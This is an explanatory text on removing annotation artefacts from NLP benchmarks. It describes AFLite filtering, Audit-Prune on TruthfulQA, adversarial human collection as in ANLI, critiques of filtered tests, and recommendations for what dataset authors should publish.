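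### Filtering with AFLite

If the examples already exist, a builder can remove the ones that are too easy to predict. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", does this without being told which cues to look for. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of common-sense questions, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. It works as follows:

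1. Train a transformer on a small part of the data, discard that part, and use the transformer to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Divide the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round and only if they reach a threshold.
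5. Repeat from step 2 until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

If the classifiers predict an example's label 16 times and get it right 14 times, its score is 0.875. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes a simpler version that runs a single round of 20 classifiers and removes every example scoring above 0.8. Running several rounds seems to matter. On SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 72.1% after a single-round filter with one model, but 62.6% after the full procedure had reduced the data to the same size.

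| SNLI accuracy, in per cent | Full data | Random subset of the same size | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| Word associations only | 54.5 | 52.0 | 41.9 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set explains only about four of RoBERTa's 30 lost points. A model given only the hypothesis still scored 48.5% on a task with three labels, so the filter had weakened the cues but not removed them. People also scored ten points lower. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may remove examples that are simply easy as well as those with artefacts.

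Some evidence suggests that filtering removes artefacts. RoBERTa did better on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on the two sentences sharing words, after training on the 182,000 pairs kept by a milder filter. On one part of HANS, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all 550,000 pairs. Filtering made little difference on several other tests.

### Is a filtered test fair?

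A filter that uses one model to choose hard examples may choose examples that are hard for that model in particular. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this by running AFLite on the test examples of four datasets with 18 different transformers as the filter. Nearly every model ranked several places lower when it was the filter, and none ranked higher.

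The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest transformer. Phang and colleagues point out that some reordering is natural when all the scores are close to chance, because a few lucky answers can move a model up several places. The ranking is no more useful even if this explains why it is unstable. They suggest combining several filter models, which would spread the penalty across more models but take more computation.

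Filtering is also more likely to keep examples with doubtful labels, and combining filters wouldn't solve this. Five people had labelled each test example in SNLI and MultiNLI, and they agreed less often on the examples that remained after filtering, especially when the filter used a strong model. If 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong and all 200 of those examples pass a filter that keeps 2,000, the error rate rises from 2% to 10%. The builder should therefore check the labels again after filtering and measure human accuracy on both the filtered test and the full one.

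### Removing a known cue with Audit-Prune

Namjoo and colleagues developed a more targeted filter, Audit-Prune, for datasets that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. It uses their six surface features, such as the number of negative words, and removes the pairs that most reinforce the differences between correct and incorrect answers. The score of a pair is

b = Σ |β| × |d|

For each feature, β is its weight in a logistic regression, and d is the difference in its value between the pair's correct and incorrect answers, in standard deviations. The sum includes a feature only if this difference has the same direction in the pair as in the whole dataset.

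Suppose that correct answers tend to be longer and contain more negative words, and that the weights are 0.8 for negation and 0.2 for length. These three invented pairs would then get the following scores:

| Pair | Difference in negation | Difference in length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

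Audit-Prune removes pair 1, refits the regression and recalculates the scores. It repeats these steps until the features' cross-validated ROC-AUC falls to a chosen limit. It then checks the removed pairs and restores any that don't push the ROC-AUC back above the limit.

With a limit of 0.53, this procedure reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and the ROC-AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. It removed 403 pairs, then restored 89 of them in the last step. Refitting was necessary, because when Namjoo and colleagues scored all the pairs once and removed them in that order, the ROC-AUC never fell below 0.583.

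They also ran AFLite on TruthfulQA until 476 pairs remained, and the six features still had a ROC-AUC of 0.603. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because that method minimises this same ROC-AUC. As Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, a low score on these features doesn't rule out other cues. AFLite covers a wider range of cues but doesn't identify them. One advantage of Audit-Prune is that it doesn't filter with a language model, which would put that model at a disadvantage on the resulting test.

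Namjoo and colleagues scored 14 language models on both the full and pruned tests to see whether the models ranked in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and about 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. So pruning changed the ranking slightly more than a typical random cut. Some models may have ranked where they did on the full test because of the surface cues, so the change isn't necessarily a fault.

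The classifiers that did badly on answers with reversed surface cues provide better evidence. Training on the pruned set raised the worst one's score on those answers from 26.7% to 45.0%. Training it on random subsets of 476 pairs gave only 24.2% on average, so the improvement didn't come from having less data. On naturally written answers, pruning made no significant difference to any of the nine classifiers based on language models.

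The pruned test covers some subjects much less well. It keeps all 11 questions about confusions of location, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics. Correct answers about superstitions are often negative, so pruning removes many of those questions. A better way to test superstitions would be to write new questions whose true answers are positive. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing the data to remove every cue would also remove what a model needs to learn.

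### Asking people to fool a model

In adversarial collection, people write examples for a model to answer and immediately learn whether it answered incorrectly. ANLI, a natural language inference dataset, used this method in three rounds, with BERT as the model in the first and RoBERTa in the other two. The surface features used by Namjoo and colleagues predict ANLI's labels less well than SNLI's, although people wrote the hypotheses in both datasets.

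Phang and colleagues tested models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the last two rounds, most did no better than chance, so the examples were hard for models other than the opponent, RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored clearly below chance, as you'd expect on examples chosen because it got them wrong, so its score doesn't show that it was the weakest model.

Bowman and Dahl argue that examples on which current models fail are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Suppose the opponent gets 80 of 100 natural examples right and the builder keeps the other 20. A new model that also gets 80 right, but makes its 20 mistakes on different examples, scores 100% on the resulting test, even though it is no more accurate than the opponent on the original 100. The selection can also remove the examples that test skills the opponent has, so the test wouldn't detect a later model that lacks those skills.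 Gardner and colleagues kept models out of their editing process for a similar reason.

Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary benchmarks, with better-designed examples, more reliable labels, larger test sets and checks for social bias. Relying on size alone takes a lot of data when scores are near the maximum. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as much test data as detecting one from 80% to 81%. The standard-error formula for two separate test samples gives a factor of only about 12, but that would still mean tens of thousands of examples instead of a few thousand. They also see a role for occasional competitions in which people try to fool several systems, alongside a conventional test. These competitions would keep the main benefit of adversarial collection, which is that people find weaknesses the builder hadn't thought of.

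### What to publish with a dataset

However careful the builder has been, some artefacts will probably remain. The people who use the dataset can find them more easily if its authors publish the following:

- **Simple baselines.** These should include word counts, length, metadata and each part of the input that shouldn't be enough by itself, all on the official split. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also recommend publishing the ROC-AUC of each surface feature. Across their ten collections, the score of a surface-feature classifier closely tracked how often human formatting fooled one public detector, with a rank correlation of 0.94. It did not predict how much accuracy detectors trained on a collection would lose elsewhere, so it can't replace a test on new sources.
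- **The source of every text.** Users need the publisher, author, date and collection method, or the model and prompt for machine-written texts. Without publisher names, nobody can make a source-disjoint split, as with ISOT. For edited texts, the authors should identify the original and the editor.
- **A source-disjoint split.** The authors should fix it before anyone trains a model, keep near-duplicates on the same side, and publish baseline scores for it next to those for a random split. If they filtered the data, they should release the removed examples and name the filter model.
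- **An estimate of label error.** People who did not choose the original labels should recheck a random sample of the final test set, recording wrong labels separately from ambiguous ones. If they find 15 wrong labels among 500, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%.
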